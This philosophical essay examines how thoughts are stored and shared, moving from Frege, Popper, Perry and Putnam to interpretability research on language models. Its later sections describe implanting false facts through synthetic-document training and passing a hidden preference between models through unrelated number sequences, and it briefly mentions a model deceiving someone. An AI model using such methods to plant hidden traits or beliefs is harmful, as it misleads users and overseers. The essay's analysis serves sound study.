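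To find out which activity the brain uses, researchers have to change that activity and see whether thought or behaviour changes with it. The mouse experiments do this, but a mouse's freezing in fear reveals little about what it has in mind. Human decoding studies reveal much more about content but usually don't change the activity. A decisive test of stored or active thoughts in a person would do both. For example, researchers would change the activity that a decoder interprets as "the bridge is closed" and check whether Ana then drives to the bridge while her other beliefs about the town stay the same.

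## Whether contents are objects that can be shared and passed on

Researchers judge a brain decoder by comparing its text with the story someone heard. In doing so, they assume that a story, a brain and a computer's output can all have roughly the same content. People also assume that content can be shared when they say that Ana and Ben both think the bridge is closed. But what kind of thing is this shared content, and does Ana pass it to Ben when she tells him about the bridge?

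### Frege's third realm

In his 1918 essay *Der Gedanke* ("The Thought"), Frege began with things that people can't share, which he called "ideas". He imagined looking at a strawberry with a colour-blind companion. Both see the same strawberry, but each has his own impression of it, and nobody can bring the two impressions together in one mind to compare them. Pains are private too. If someone pities Frege for his pain, the pain is still Frege's and the pity is still the other person's.

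If thoughts were ideas in individual minds, nobody should speak of "the" theorem of Pythagoras, only of "my theorem" and "your theorem". If Ana said the theorem was true and Ben said it was false, they wouldn't contradict each other, because each would be talking about something in their own mind. Frege compared this kind of dispute to two people arguing over whether a hundred-mark note is genuine when each means the note in his own pocket. People also couldn't work on geometry together, because each would have a private one.

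But people do contradict each other about geometry, so Frege concluded that a thought isn't an idea. It isn't a physical thing either, since nobody can see or touch it. He therefore placed thoughts in a "third realm" of things that the senses can't perceive but that, unlike ideas, don't need an owner. On his view, the theorem was true before anyone discovered it, just as a planet affects other planets before anyone has seen it.

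This is a good argument that people can share contents, but the claim that there is a third realm needs more support. For Ana and Ben to disagree, it must be possible to compare their thoughts. Frege argued that people can't compare their sense impressions, and he assumed that they couldn't compare thoughts either if thoughts were in the mind. Yet people seem to compare thoughts whenever they talk. If two thoughts can match in content, as Moltmann holds, Ana and Ben can contradict each other without any third thing that existed before them both. And before Pythagoras there may have been only a fact about triangles, not a true thought. Frege would have rejected this because he held that a fact is a true thought, but that is part of the theory he was defending.

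### Popper's World 3

The philosopher of science Karl Popper also believed in shared contents, but thought people make them. In *Three Worlds*, Popper (1978) distinguishes the physical world (World 1), the world of experiences and thought processes (World 2), and the world of products of the human mind, such as theories, symphonies and plans (World 3). Popper (1968) had earlier called World 3 "the third world".

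Like Frege, Popper separated contents from thought processes. He described the content of a statement as what a translator tries to preserve. He also held that only contents can be incompatible with each other, as some of the Buddha's thoughts are with some of Christ's.

Popper argued that theories have consequences nobody has thought of, so a content is not just an aspect of the thinking that people have actually done, as a sceptic could claim. Einstein worked out special relativity in 1905 and found that E = mc² followed from it only after writing his first paper on the theory. Other consequences may never occur to anyone. Similarly, mathematicians have discovered that the prime numbers never run out, although no physical object contains the whole infinite series of whole numbers.

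These examples show that a theory commits people to more than they have in mind, but it is less clear whether the examples show that the theory is an object. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal in countless positions that nobody will ever reach, and we can say this without supposing that each position already exists somewhere.

Popper also argued that World 3 is real because it has effects. Theories of flight have changed the physical world by helping people to build aeroplanes and airports. He expected materialists to reply that the books and the engineers' brains were enough to cause these changes. He answered that the engineers could cause them only because they had grasped the theory. He conceded that, as far as he knew, contents act on the physical world only through a mind that grasps them, so his argument depends on what it is to grasp a theory.

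### How anyone grasps a timeless object

Ana knows about the barrier because light from it reached her eyes. If the content of her thought is outside space and time, it can't send her light or anything else, so we need another explanation of how she grasps it. According to Rousse's *Demythologizing the Third Realm* (2015), Frege himself called grasping a thought "perhaps the most mysterious of all" processes. In *Frege on Knowing the Third Realm*, Burge points out a similar gap in Frege's main project, which was meant to explain the nature of our knowledge of arithmetic but contains very little about how we know arithmetic's foundations.

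Frege's best attempt at an answer starts from ordinary seeing. Two people looking at a tree have different images on their retinas but see the tree in the same place. Sense impressions alone would confine each of them to an inner world, so Frege argued that seeing must also involve something non-sensory. He suggested that if something non-sensory can put people in touch with a shared outer world, it might also put them in touch with thoughts. But this comparison leaves grasping a thought as puzzling as perception and explains neither. Seeing a tree at least involves light, which has no counterpart in grasping a thought.

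Rousse thinks the non-sensory ingredient is the ability to use language, and that to understand the sentence "the bridge is closed" is to grasp the thought. Following the philosopher Thomas Ricketts, he treats the third realm as a metaphor for the familiar fact that assertions can contradict each other and expressions of feeling can't. "The bridge is open" contradicts "the bridge is closed", but one diner's contented sigh doesn't contradict another's groan of discomfort. On this reading there is no gap between thinkers and timeless objects, because Frege never meant to posit such objects.

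Burge sees no evidence that Frege separated factual claims from non-factual ones in the way this reading needs. Rousse replies that Frege often warned readers about his metaphors, including "grasp". Still, Frege argued for the third realm and wrote that it must be recognised, which suggests he did not mean it as a figure of speech. Kamangar (2021) describes the literal, Platonist reading as dominant. Rousse's suggestion seems better as an account of thoughts than as an account of Frege, since it allows for disagreement without positing objects that nobody could explain how to reach.

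### Ryle's penny

Gilbert Ryle thought that philosophers invented such objects because of a feature of grammar. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, nobody is misled by a sentence like "*gesperrt* means what 'closed' means". But people also say "the meaning of *gesperrt* is the same as the meaning of 'closed'", and then "the meaning of" looks like a description of some item, as "our village policeman" describes a man. Ryle held that there is no such item, and that learning what a word means is like learning a drill, not like coming across a new object.

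He also rejected the picture of words as vehicles that carry meanings as cargo, and he compared a word to a penny. A penny is a metal disc that people use in a certain way. This use makes it more than a disc, since a disc of the same size and metal from a machine shop won't buy anything, but the use isn't an invisible second part that the mint attached. Likewise, "closed" is a noise that people use in a certain way, and its meaning isn't a separate thing that the noise carries.

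When Ben sends Ana a pound from his phone, one bank lowers a number and another raises one. This counts as payment only because of how people and banks treat those numbers, and nothing has to pass between the banks except signals. The example therefore supports Ryle, and not the objection that value travels separately from coins. It shows how something can keep its value when the vehicle changes, even though the value was never a part of the vehicle.

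The comparison works less well for unspoken thoughts. A penny gets its value from a public practice, and the words on Ana's note get their meaning in the same way. Ana needed no such practice to think that the bridge was closed. Ryle would have said that looking for a brain state with that content was a mistake. But anyone who thinks there are such states needs another way to explain what makes the content of two of them the same.

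### Contents as measurements

Donald Davidson, Robert Matthews and other philosophers have suggested that we use propositions to describe minds much as we use numbers to describe temperatures. Two pans of water at 20 °C have exactly the same temperature, but the water doesn't contain the number 20, and neither pan got its temperature from the other. In the same way, "Ana believes that the bridge is closed" identifies her state by its position among all possible beliefs. Ben's state can have the same position, although neither of them contains a proposition.

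Only some features of the numbers correspond to features of the water. The steps from 20 °C to 25 °C and from 25 °C to 30 °C are equal, and they are still equal in Fahrenheit, where the three temperatures are 68, 77 and 86 degrees. But 40 is twice 20, while the corresponding Fahrenheit figures are 104 and 68, so the doubling depends on the scale. The same caution applies to describing beliefs with sentences. The sentence "the bridge is closed" has a subject and a predicate, but it doesn't follow that Ana's belief has two parts.

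This view is attractive because it explains how contents can be exact and shareable without placing them inside anyone or in a third realm that people have to reach. Numbers may also be abstract objects, but the water doesn't need to grasp them.

Its main difficulty is to say what the propositions measure. Physicists can describe what temperatures measure without using numbers. If two bodies touch, heat flows from the hotter one to the colder one, and if no heat flows, physicists assign them the same number. For beliefs, we would need relations among mental states that we can describe without mentioning contents and that match relations among propositions. The obvious candidate is a tendency for one state to cause another whenever the first state's proposition implies the second's. This match is less reliable than the one between temperature and heat flow, because people miss implications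 of what they believe and some of their beliefs contradict each other.

Fodor could say that the propositions track the structure of Ana's inner sentences, but then the measurement view no longer replaces inner items. Davidson answered that an interpreter can ascribe beliefs to people only by treating them as largely rational. This allows for some mistakes, but it also makes ascribing beliefs less like reading a thermometer, which requires no such assumption.

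Unlike the water, Ana can consider what she believes, wonder whether it is true and give it up. Defenders of the measurement view have to explain this too, presumably by saying that Ana also uses a sentence to pick out her belief when she considers it.

### What happens when Ana tells Ben

Frege's account of communication doesn't depend on the third realm. When Ana speaks to Ben, she changes something in the world they share, in this case the air between them. Ben perceives the change, which leads him to grasp a thought and, if all goes well, to take it to be true. Frege contrasted this with handing over a hammer. The hammer passes from one person's control to another's, and the new owner's grip slightly alters it. A thought doesn't leave the speaker, and grasping it doesn't alter it in any important way.

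If Ana gives Ben anything by telling him about a bridge, she also keeps it. "Giving" can still be the right word, since she could give him a copy of a photograph and keep the original. But Ben receives sound, which is useful to him only because he knows English. If Ana spoke Polish and he didn't know the language, the same amount of Shannon information could reach his ear, but he would learn nothing about the bridge.

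In 1979 the linguist Michael Reddy argued that English encourages the mistaken idea that language carries thoughts from one head to another, like a pipe. People say that speakers put ideas into words and get their thoughts across, and that listeners extract the meaning or find the words empty. Reddy called this the conduit metaphor and estimated that at least 70 per cent of the expressions English speakers use to talk about language rely on it.

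As an alternative, Reddy imagined people living in separate enclosures who can send each other drawings but can never visit or exchange objects. A woman whose enclosure is full of trees designs a wooden rake for gathering leaves and sends out the plans. Her neighbour, who has mostly rocks, builds it in stone and thinks it is for digging up rocks. They may need many more drawings to discover that they have been making different tools. On the pipe picture, a failure to understand needs a special explanation, whereas in Reddy's enclosures understanding takes work, and each person has to build the result from materials already in their own enclosure.

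Knowing the code isn't enough either. In their 1986 book *Relevance*, Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson argued that words give a listener evidence of what the speaker means, and that the listener has to infer the rest. Ana's words don't specify which bridge she means, or whether it is closed to pedestrians too. Ben works this out from what he knows about the town and Ana. He may also infer that she is advising him to take the ferry, though she hasn't said so. If they are both watching a bus drive across the bridge, he will probably conclude that she is joking.

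Ben's thought may not match Ana's exactly, since they think of the bridge in different ways. Sperber and Wilson accept this and say that communication can succeed without reproducing the speaker's thought in the listener. Frege was stricter about what counts as the same thought, but he held that choosing "steed" or "nag" over "horse" doesn't change the thought a sentence expresses. He said the same of adding "unfortunately", though Ana may still want Ben to notice that word.

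The roads office and Ben's phone come closer to the pipe picture, because engineers have agreed in advance on a number for every stretch of road and the program can look up which bridge the office means. But it needs the same list of numbers as the office. If the office renumbered its roads and the phone kept the old list, every digit could arrive intact and the program might still mark a street on the other side of town as closed.

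### "I", "here" and "now"

Copying Ana's inner state straight into Ben, without using language, would avoid problems with codes. If this were possible, and the state did the same job in his brain as in hers, would he then have her thought?

Frege admitted that some thoughts can be grasped by only one person, which is awkward for him because he placed thoughts in a third realm on the ground that different people could grasp the same one. In his example, Dr Gustav Lauben thinks that he has been wounded. Frege says that everyone is presented to himself in a special way in which he is presented to nobody else, so only Dr Lauben can grasp the thought he has when he thinks of himself in this way. To tell others, he has to use "I" in a sense that they can grasp too, such as "the person who is speaking to you now".

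The American philosopher John Perry illustrated the problem in 1979 by describing how he once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. Then Perry realised that he was the shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and adjusted his own sack only when he came to think "*I* am making a mess". No description of the shopper would have had the same effect unless he also believed that he himself fitted it.

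Perry concluded that we have to separate what someone believes from the state in which they believe it. Suppose Ana, at the barrier, thinks "I can't get across here", and a machine copies her state into Ben, who is sitting in his kitchen. Ben now thinks that he, Ben, can't get across his kitchen. He is in the same state as Ana, but his belief is different, and false. Ana wanted him to believe that *she* couldn't get across *there*, and for that he needs a different state from hers. Passing on the content of thoughts like these therefore requires changing the state.

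The same problem arises within one person over time. Frege noted that someone who wants to repeat tomorrow what she said today using the word "today" must say "yesterday" instead. He also held that a sentence such as "this tree has green leaves" doesn't express a complete thought without the time of speaking. In winter, the same words express a different thought, and the earlier thought is still true. By that standard, Ana's thought at six o'clock was that the bridge was closed *then*. To keep that thought overnight, she must update how she thinks of it. If she believes at breakfast that the bridge is *still* closed, she believes something further. If her memory merely preserved her evening state, she would believe every morning that it was six o'clock and she was standing at a barrier.

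In a 2013 book, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever disagreed with Perry that "I" and "here" are special. They argued that his cases are examples of a more general puzzle, since someone can also fail to realise that Clark Kent is Superman. They may be right, but "here" would still pick out one place for Ana and another for Ben, so exact copying would still fail.

### The same brain state in different surroundings

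Hilary Putnam's best-known thought experiment, published in 1975, extends the problem to ordinary words. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps has a different, complicated chemical formula, which he shortened to XYZ. In 1750, before anybody knew the chemistry of either liquid, a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could be alike in every inner respect. But the man on Earth would use "water" to refer to H₂O, while his double would use it to refer to XYZ. Putnam concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

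Human bodies contain water, so the doubles can't be exactly alike, but using a substance that people don't contain avoids this problem. Putnam was writing about the meanings of words, and others, notably Tyler Burge, extended his point to thoughts. If the man on Earth thinks that water quenches thirst, his thought is about H₂O, unlike his double's.

Ana could have a double too, a woman in a distant town that looks just like hers, with exactly the same brain state and an identical barrier in front of her. The double also thinks "the bridge is closed", but she is thinking of the bridge in front of her and has never been near Ana's. If her bridge has reopened and workmen forgot to remove the barrier, her thought is false while Ana's is true. The two brains are the same, so the difference in content must come from their surroundings.

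*Information-Theoretic Philosophy of Mind* quotes Dretske's matching conclusion that a belief, as a vehicle, is in the head, but what someone believes typically isn't. Winning and Bechtel leave the wider dispute aside, because even if contents depend on things outside the head, one person can still tell another something and the other can take up the same content. That is true of Ana and Ben, who live in the same town and can both refer to the same bridge, but it may not hold for a copy sent somewhere else.

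An exact copy of Ana's whole brain would presumably reason as she does, say the same words and set off for a ferry. If experience depends only on the state of the brain, being the copy would also feel the same. But the brain state alone wouldn't determine which bridge the copy was thinking of, whom it meant by "I", or whether its beliefs were true. On Martin and Deutscher's account, remembering requires the right causal history, so the brain state also wouldn't determine whether the copy remembered the barrier or only seemed to.

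A copy made from Ana would have a better claim to share her thoughts about the bridge than a double who resembled her by accident. A photocopy of her note is still about the bridge by the mill because it was copied from a note about that bridge, whereas the same marks left by spilled ink would not be about any bridge. A deliberate copy of Ana might similarly inherit the subject of her thoughts, at least until it had spent long enough among other bridges. If so, what its thoughts are about would depend partly on its history.

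Internalists hold that at least one important kind of content depends only on what is inside the thinker. They reply that Ana and her double both turn round and look for a ferry for the same reasons, so a psychologist who wants to explain what they do needs whatever they have in common. In 1987 Fodor called this narrow content and proposed that it is a function, in the mathematical sense, from surroundings to ordinary contents. For Ana's state, the function yields the content that the bridge by the mill is closed when the surroundings are her own town, and that the other bridge is closed when they are the other town. Perry's cases fit the same pattern, since "I can't get across here" yields one content for Ana at the barrier and another for Ben in his kitchen. An exact copy of a brain state would have the same narrow content as the original.

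This reply seems right about explaining behaviour, and it gives a clear sense in which a thinker's state could be copied without loss. The drawback is that narrow content is true or false only given particular surroundings, so it can't be what Ana told Ben. It also can't explain when two people contradict each other, as Frege wanted shared thoughts to do. If Ana says "the bridge is closed" and a woman in the other town says "the bridge isn't closed", one accepts the narrow content that the other rejects, yet they haven't contradicted each other and could both be right.

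## What language models store, and whether it can be read, edited and copied

Anyone who has a language model's weights can copy the model exactly, as easily as any other file, which nobody can do with a human brain. Researchers can also record every number the model computes, change any of them, and ask the same question again from the same starting state. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that researchers therefore have perfect low-level access to a system whose overall workings remain opaque.

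Researchers regularly change a language model's internal activity and observe how its behavior changes. They can't yet do the same with a person, such as by changing the brain activity that a decoder interprets as "the bridge is closed" and seeing where Ana then drives.

### Where a model keeps a fact

Suppose a model's training text often placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris. Training adjusted many weights slightly, so that "Paris" became a likely continuation of "The Eiffel Tower is in", but the model need not have stored any of the original sentences word for word. When someone types those words, the model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer can bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then transforms each token's list. The prediction depends only on the last token's list in the last layer, so any relevant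 information about the tower has to reach that list.

The fact is therefore always in the weights but affects the activations only when the text makes it relevant. Accordingly, Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, associates standing attitudes with weights and occurrent attitudes with activations.

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to find out where in the language model GPT-J this fact was. Their method, causal tracing, had three steps:

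1. They ran the sentence normally, saved all the activations, and got the answer "Paris".
2. They ran it again with the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" corrupted, which destroyed the answer.
3. They restored the saved activations one place at a time, to see which of them brought "Paris" back.

The last layer mattered most, as one would expect, since the answer comes from there. Certain activations in a middle layer mattered second most. The researchers then changed the weights in that region so that the model produced "Rome". The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the Eiffel Tower to fly to Rome.

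The new fact didn't carry over to every related prompt, although the method had at first seemed to find a belief and rewrite it. Chalmers reports that "Rome has a tower called" didn't lead the edited model to the Eiffel Tower, and that such methods treat "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing was also a poor guide to where to edit, because changing other layers often worked as well or better. These experiments support the storage claim, since a lasting change in the weights changed the answers, but not the discreteness claim, since changing an answer by editing one place doesn't show that the fact was stored there.

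### Whether an edited fact spreads

When Ana hears that the bridge has reopened, many of her dispositions change together. Editing a language model so that only its answer to "Is the bridge open?" changed would be more like teaching Ana to recite a sentence than changing her mind.

In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Stewart Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of giving a model a false fact: stating it in the prompt, editing the weights directly, and training the model further on many machine-written documents that took the fact for granted. They checked whether the fact affected answers to questions several steps removed from it, and whether the model still answered as if the fact were true when challenged or told to scrutinise its beliefs. They also checked whether the model's activations for the false fact resembled those for facts it had learned in ordinary training.

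Facts taught by training on documents often passed all these tests, while prompts and direct edits did not instill facts as deeply. Training on documents worked less well for facts that contradicted basic knowledge about the world. Those facts remained brittle, and their activations differed detectably from those for genuine knowledge.

So a fact introduced after the original training can spread to its consequences, roughly as a changed belief should. But the method didn't target any particular location in the model. It was more like spending months reading newspapers that all mention the reopened bridge. This is better evidence for storage than Meng's experiment, but weaker support for the idea that each belief has its own record. The separate facts might still correspond to separate combinations of weights, as they did in the two-weight network that judged the bridge and the ferry.

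### Reading a state and checking that the model uses it

To read activations, researchers often use a probe, a small program trained on examples whose answers they already know. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results. Suppose "Paris is the capital of France" produces the activations 4 and 1, and "Rome is the capital of France" produces 1 and 3. A probe that subtracts the second number from the first gets 3 for the Paris sentence and −2 for the Rome sentence, so it can classify positive scores as true.

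But the first number may only measure how strongly "Paris" is associated with "France". "Paris is not the capital of France" would then get a high score too. Something like this seems to have happened to probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built in 2023. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had given the probes some training on other negated sentences.

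A brain decoder has the same weakness, because it may pick up a difference that the brain doesn't use. In a language model, researchers can test whether a difference is used by changing it. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on moves in the board game Othello and built probes that read the state of the board from its activations. They then altered the activations so that the probe's reading of one square changed from black to white. The network's next moves fit the altered board. This supports the processing claim, because the network computed its moves from a state that represented the board, at least in the sense that changing the state changed the moves to match.

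Sparse autoencoders, unlike probes, don't require someone to decide in advance what to look for. They are networks that learn to re-express a model's activations using a very large set of units, only a few of which are active at once. Chalmers describes one that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It had 34 million units, with around 100 active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, though Claude itself did the interpreting. One unit responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model kept writing about the bridge.

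These units are the closest thing so far to a list of separate items inside a language model, but they mostly represent concepts. A unit for a bridge doesn't record whether the bridge is closed. The units also match their concepts only loosely, since other bridges can activate the Golden Gate unit.

Probes can also read combinations of concepts. Jiahai Feng and colleagues used three probes on sentences about who lives where: one to find names, another to find countries, and a third to find which name went with which country. With all three, they could read from the model's activations that Greg lives in Italy. The third probe relied on an earlier finding that when two concepts belong together, their activation patterns share values in a particular part of the activation space. This result gives some support to the discreteness claim for whole thoughts, and the representations have a little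 of the structure Fodor expected, with parts that can recombine. But the result covers only a small and very regular set of sentences.

### When a state would count as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like. All four come in degrees:

- **Accuracy.** On questions where we would expect the model to know the answer, the state should usually mark truths as true.
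- **Coherence.** If the state marks "the bridge is closed" as true, it should mark "the bridge is not closed" as false, and it should give the same verdict on "the cup is to the right of the dog" as on "the dog is to the left of the cup". It should also cover combinations of sentences joined by words like "and".
- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading the state should work for bridges, numbers and French authors.
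- **Use.** The model should rely on the state in working out what to produce.

No single condition is enough. A state that tracked what most people in the West believe, or what is easy to verify online, could be coherent and also accurate on every usable test set, because test sets have to consist of settled facts. "Use" is therefore the most important condition, and the hardest to test. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest changing the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, then asking which item to take out into the rain. If the answer changes from an umbrella to a newspaper, the model was relying on that state. But a model trying to deceive someone would also do better with true beliefs, so the effect the state should have depends on what else the model is doing.

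Uniformity is a different sort of condition, which Herrmann and Levinstein say they include partly because uniform states are useful to *us*. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the activation pattern separating true from false could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein count as weak evidence against uniformity. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject would be harder to read, but it isn't obvious why it would believe less. On Schwitzgebel's account, for example, only what the model is disposed to do would matter.

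A failed test isn't always evidence against belief. Models have often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deflating Deflationism* that a model may receive this word as three tokens, with no direct access to the letters, so the mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People also answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know it was Noah. Failures count against a belief only when a missing belief explains them better than another limitation does. The advice about flying to Rome is some evidence of belief, but the edited model's failure to connect Rome with the tower is hard to explain by how the model receives its input.

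### A log of a model's attitudes

Chalmers proposes a more ambitious project, which he calls thought logging. A program would take in everything about a model's computations and produce a running list of the model's attitudes. In his example, the log for a chess program records the goal of winning, then a judgement, held with probability 0.8, that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move.

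He wants the log to contain whole propositions, not just concepts. If a log shows only that "kill" and "humans" are active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. The log also needs to include the model's attitude to each proposition, since a model might expect a war, aim at one, or suppose one for the sake of argument.

A complete log of a model's attitudes might be infinite, because anyone who believes that the bridge is closed arguably also believes that it is closed or the moon is made of cheese, and so on for any other alternative. Chalmers suggests logging only occurrent attitudes, or only the most important ones. Probes and causal tracing need a list of propositions to test, so they can't find a thought that nobody anticipated. They are also much better at finding belief-like states than goals or suppositions.

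Another question is what fixes the content of an entry. Researchers who label a unit by what activates it rely on the information it carries, while those who label it by what happens when they amplify it rely on its use. Chalmers notes that most philosophers doubt that either information or use would give a complete theory of content. If Putnam was right about Twin Earth, content also depends on the model's surroundings, which are outside the computation. Chalmers would either let the log include facts about the surroundings or settle for narrow content, which depends only on what is inside the model.

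Chalmers expects the project to take decades. He tries to keep it separate from the dispute about whether models have minds by allowing "generalized" attitudes that even a thermostat can have. That makes sense for engineers, who need to know what a model is aiming at, but a log of these attitudes couldn't by itself establish that the model thinks or that its states are discrete. Chalmers says a network can have propositional attitudes without being built around them, and a log written in sentences could impose divisions that aren't in the network's states, as the text from Horikawa's brain decoder might for brain activity.

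### Words a model is ready to produce

In July 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that comes closer to listing what a model is working with at a given moment. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) starts from global workspace theory. According to this theory, the human brain does most of its work in specialised processes that run in parallel, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. The researchers asked whether a language model has any set of states that does the same job as this workspace. They took no position on whether models have experiences.

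Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how much a small change in each activation at one layer would change each number in the final layer, for the current token and later ones. Averaging over a thousand texts removes effects specific to any one text. The result gives, for each token in the model's vocabulary, the pattern of activations that tends to make the model produce that token at some point, if the occasion arises. Reading the lens gives a list of words the model is, in this sense, ready to produce.

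Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered "8". The word "spider" did not appear in the text, but it was prominent in the lens at the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" patterns in the activations, leaving everything else unchanged, the model answered "6".

On 50 questions with a hidden step of this kind, swapping the pattern for that step produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the hidden step took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model first identified the animal and then computed its number of legs. This makes it less likely that the swap worked just because the pattern for "ant" contains a bit of "6".

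A model can also use one pattern to answer different questions. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China", the model answered questions about France's capital, language and continent with China's. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked 76 times, and 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

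Another experiment shows that the lens doesn't capture everything a model does with a piece of information. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question that followed. It answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it went on in fluent Spanish. So the model had the information that the passage was Spanish in at least two forms, and only one affected what it reported.

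These results are strong evidence for the processing claim, because a state with an identifiable subject feeds into several different computations, and changing it changes their results in the appropriate way. The evidence for discreteness is mixed. Around 25 of these patterns are active at a time, and researchers can swap one for another. But together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations, and several may jointly represent one idea. The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token.

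The lens also yields words, which aren't thoughts on their own. When the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the lens, but that didn't amount to a judgment about oranges. A subject also appeared more often when the model was told to ignore it than when it wasn't mentioned, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. If "bridge" and "closed" appeared together, the model might be representing that the bridge is closed, that it isn't, or what would follow if it were.

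Most of this work comes from a company studying its own models, so it calls for some caution. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, write that the report was still changing in May and June, partly in response to their questions. The two neuroscientists had helped develop the theory the report draws on. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

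### Injected concepts

If a model says that it is thinking about the sea, this could be a report on its activations or just the kind of thing people write, and conversation alone can't settle which. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first released by Anthropic in October 2025, Lindsey (2026) therefore put known concepts into models and looked at what they reported. To get a pattern for "oceans", Lindsey can record the activations when a model is about to answer "Tell me about oceans" and subtract the average for other words. He then adds this pattern to the activations in an unrelated conversation and asks the model whether it notices an injected thought.

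*Introspection or entropy?*, a later re-examination using open models, reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. They failed in the rest, so such reports are unreliable. But guessing would succeed far less often, because the concept could be almost anything.

Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether models can distinguish their own words from words inserted into their answers. The experimenter added an out-of-place word to a model's answer and asked if the model had meant to write it. Models tended to say they had not. They were more likely to say the word was intended if the experimenter had also injected the matching concept into their activations before the word. Their answers therefore depended partly on earlier activations and not only on the text.

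In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the basic experiment on large open models. The models could often detect that something was wrong but couldn't identify it, and their wrong guesses favoured common, concrete words such as "apple". Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found moderate detection rates and no false alarms, and they trace the ability mostly to the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Further training can also improve it. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a fairly small model learned to name injected concepts, such as "volcano", that hadn't appeared in its training for the task.

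Results from Gurnee and colleagues may explain part of the difference. The researchers split each concept's pattern into the part that the J-lens captures, typically 6 or 7%, and the rest. Injecting the captured part led the model to report the concept nearly as often as injecting the J-lens pattern itself. Injecting the rest produced few reports, even at several times the strength.

Concept injection supports the processing claim, because an internal state contributes to a later report about it. It also supports a narrow version of the transfer claim. The experimenter takes a pattern from one conversation and puts it into another, where the same subject sometimes comes up. But the transfer is between two runs of one model, like copying a file between two computers of the same make. The pattern carries a concept such as "oceans", which can't be true or false.

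### Passing on a trait through numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that one model can pass a preference to another through data that doesn't mention it. They instructed a model to love owls and had it produce sequences of numbers, with no words in them. They then trained a second copy of the original model, without the instruction, on these sequences. When they asked the second copy for its favourite animal, it chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the training. Training on numbers from a model without the instruction had no such effect.

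Showing the student the same numbers in its prompt, without training it on them, didn't pass on the preference. The preference also generally didn't pass between models that had started from different weights. A hidden code that any model could learn therefore wouldn't explain the transfer.

The two-weight network from the discussion of stored beliefs shows how this is possible. It answers a question with the code (x, y) by computing ax + by, where a and b are its weights. Suppose both weights start at 0, and a high answer to the question (1, 1) counts as liking owls. The teacher learns to like owls by changing its weights to (1, 1), so its answer to that question becomes 2. On an unrelated number task with the code (1, 0), the teacher's answer is 1. A student that also starts with the weights (0, 0) and learns to copy the teacher's answer on the number task ends up with the weights (1, 0).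 Its answer to the owl question rises from 0 to 1, though it was trained only on the number task. If the student had started with the weights (3, 0), the same training would have lowered its answer to the owl question from 3 to 1.

Cloud and colleagues proved a similar general result. If a teacher and student start with the same weights and the teacher has taken a small enough training step, a small step towards copying the teacher on any data can't move the student's weights away from the teacher's. In the toy case, if the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by d, training on an input x moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of (d · x)x. The dot product of that movement with d is a positive multiple of (d · x)², which is never negative.

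The sea slugs that received RNA from shocked slugs gained only a heightened reflex. The transfer between models is more specific, since the student came to prefer owls and not some other animal. It supports the claim that something a model has acquired can pass to another model. But it differs from Ana telling Ben about the bridge. Ben understands what she says, and would have understood it from a stranger whose brain had developed quite differently from his. The student's weights change through data that, as far as anyone can tell by reading it, isn't about owls. A preference for owls also can't be true or false, although nothing in the toy network rules out passing on an answer about a bridge in the same way.

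### Is the written reasoning the thought?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text consists of separate sentences with explicit contents, and anyone can copy it. If it were a record of the model's thinking, the discreteness and transfer claims would be easy to establish, and it would provide much of the thought log that Chalmers proposes.

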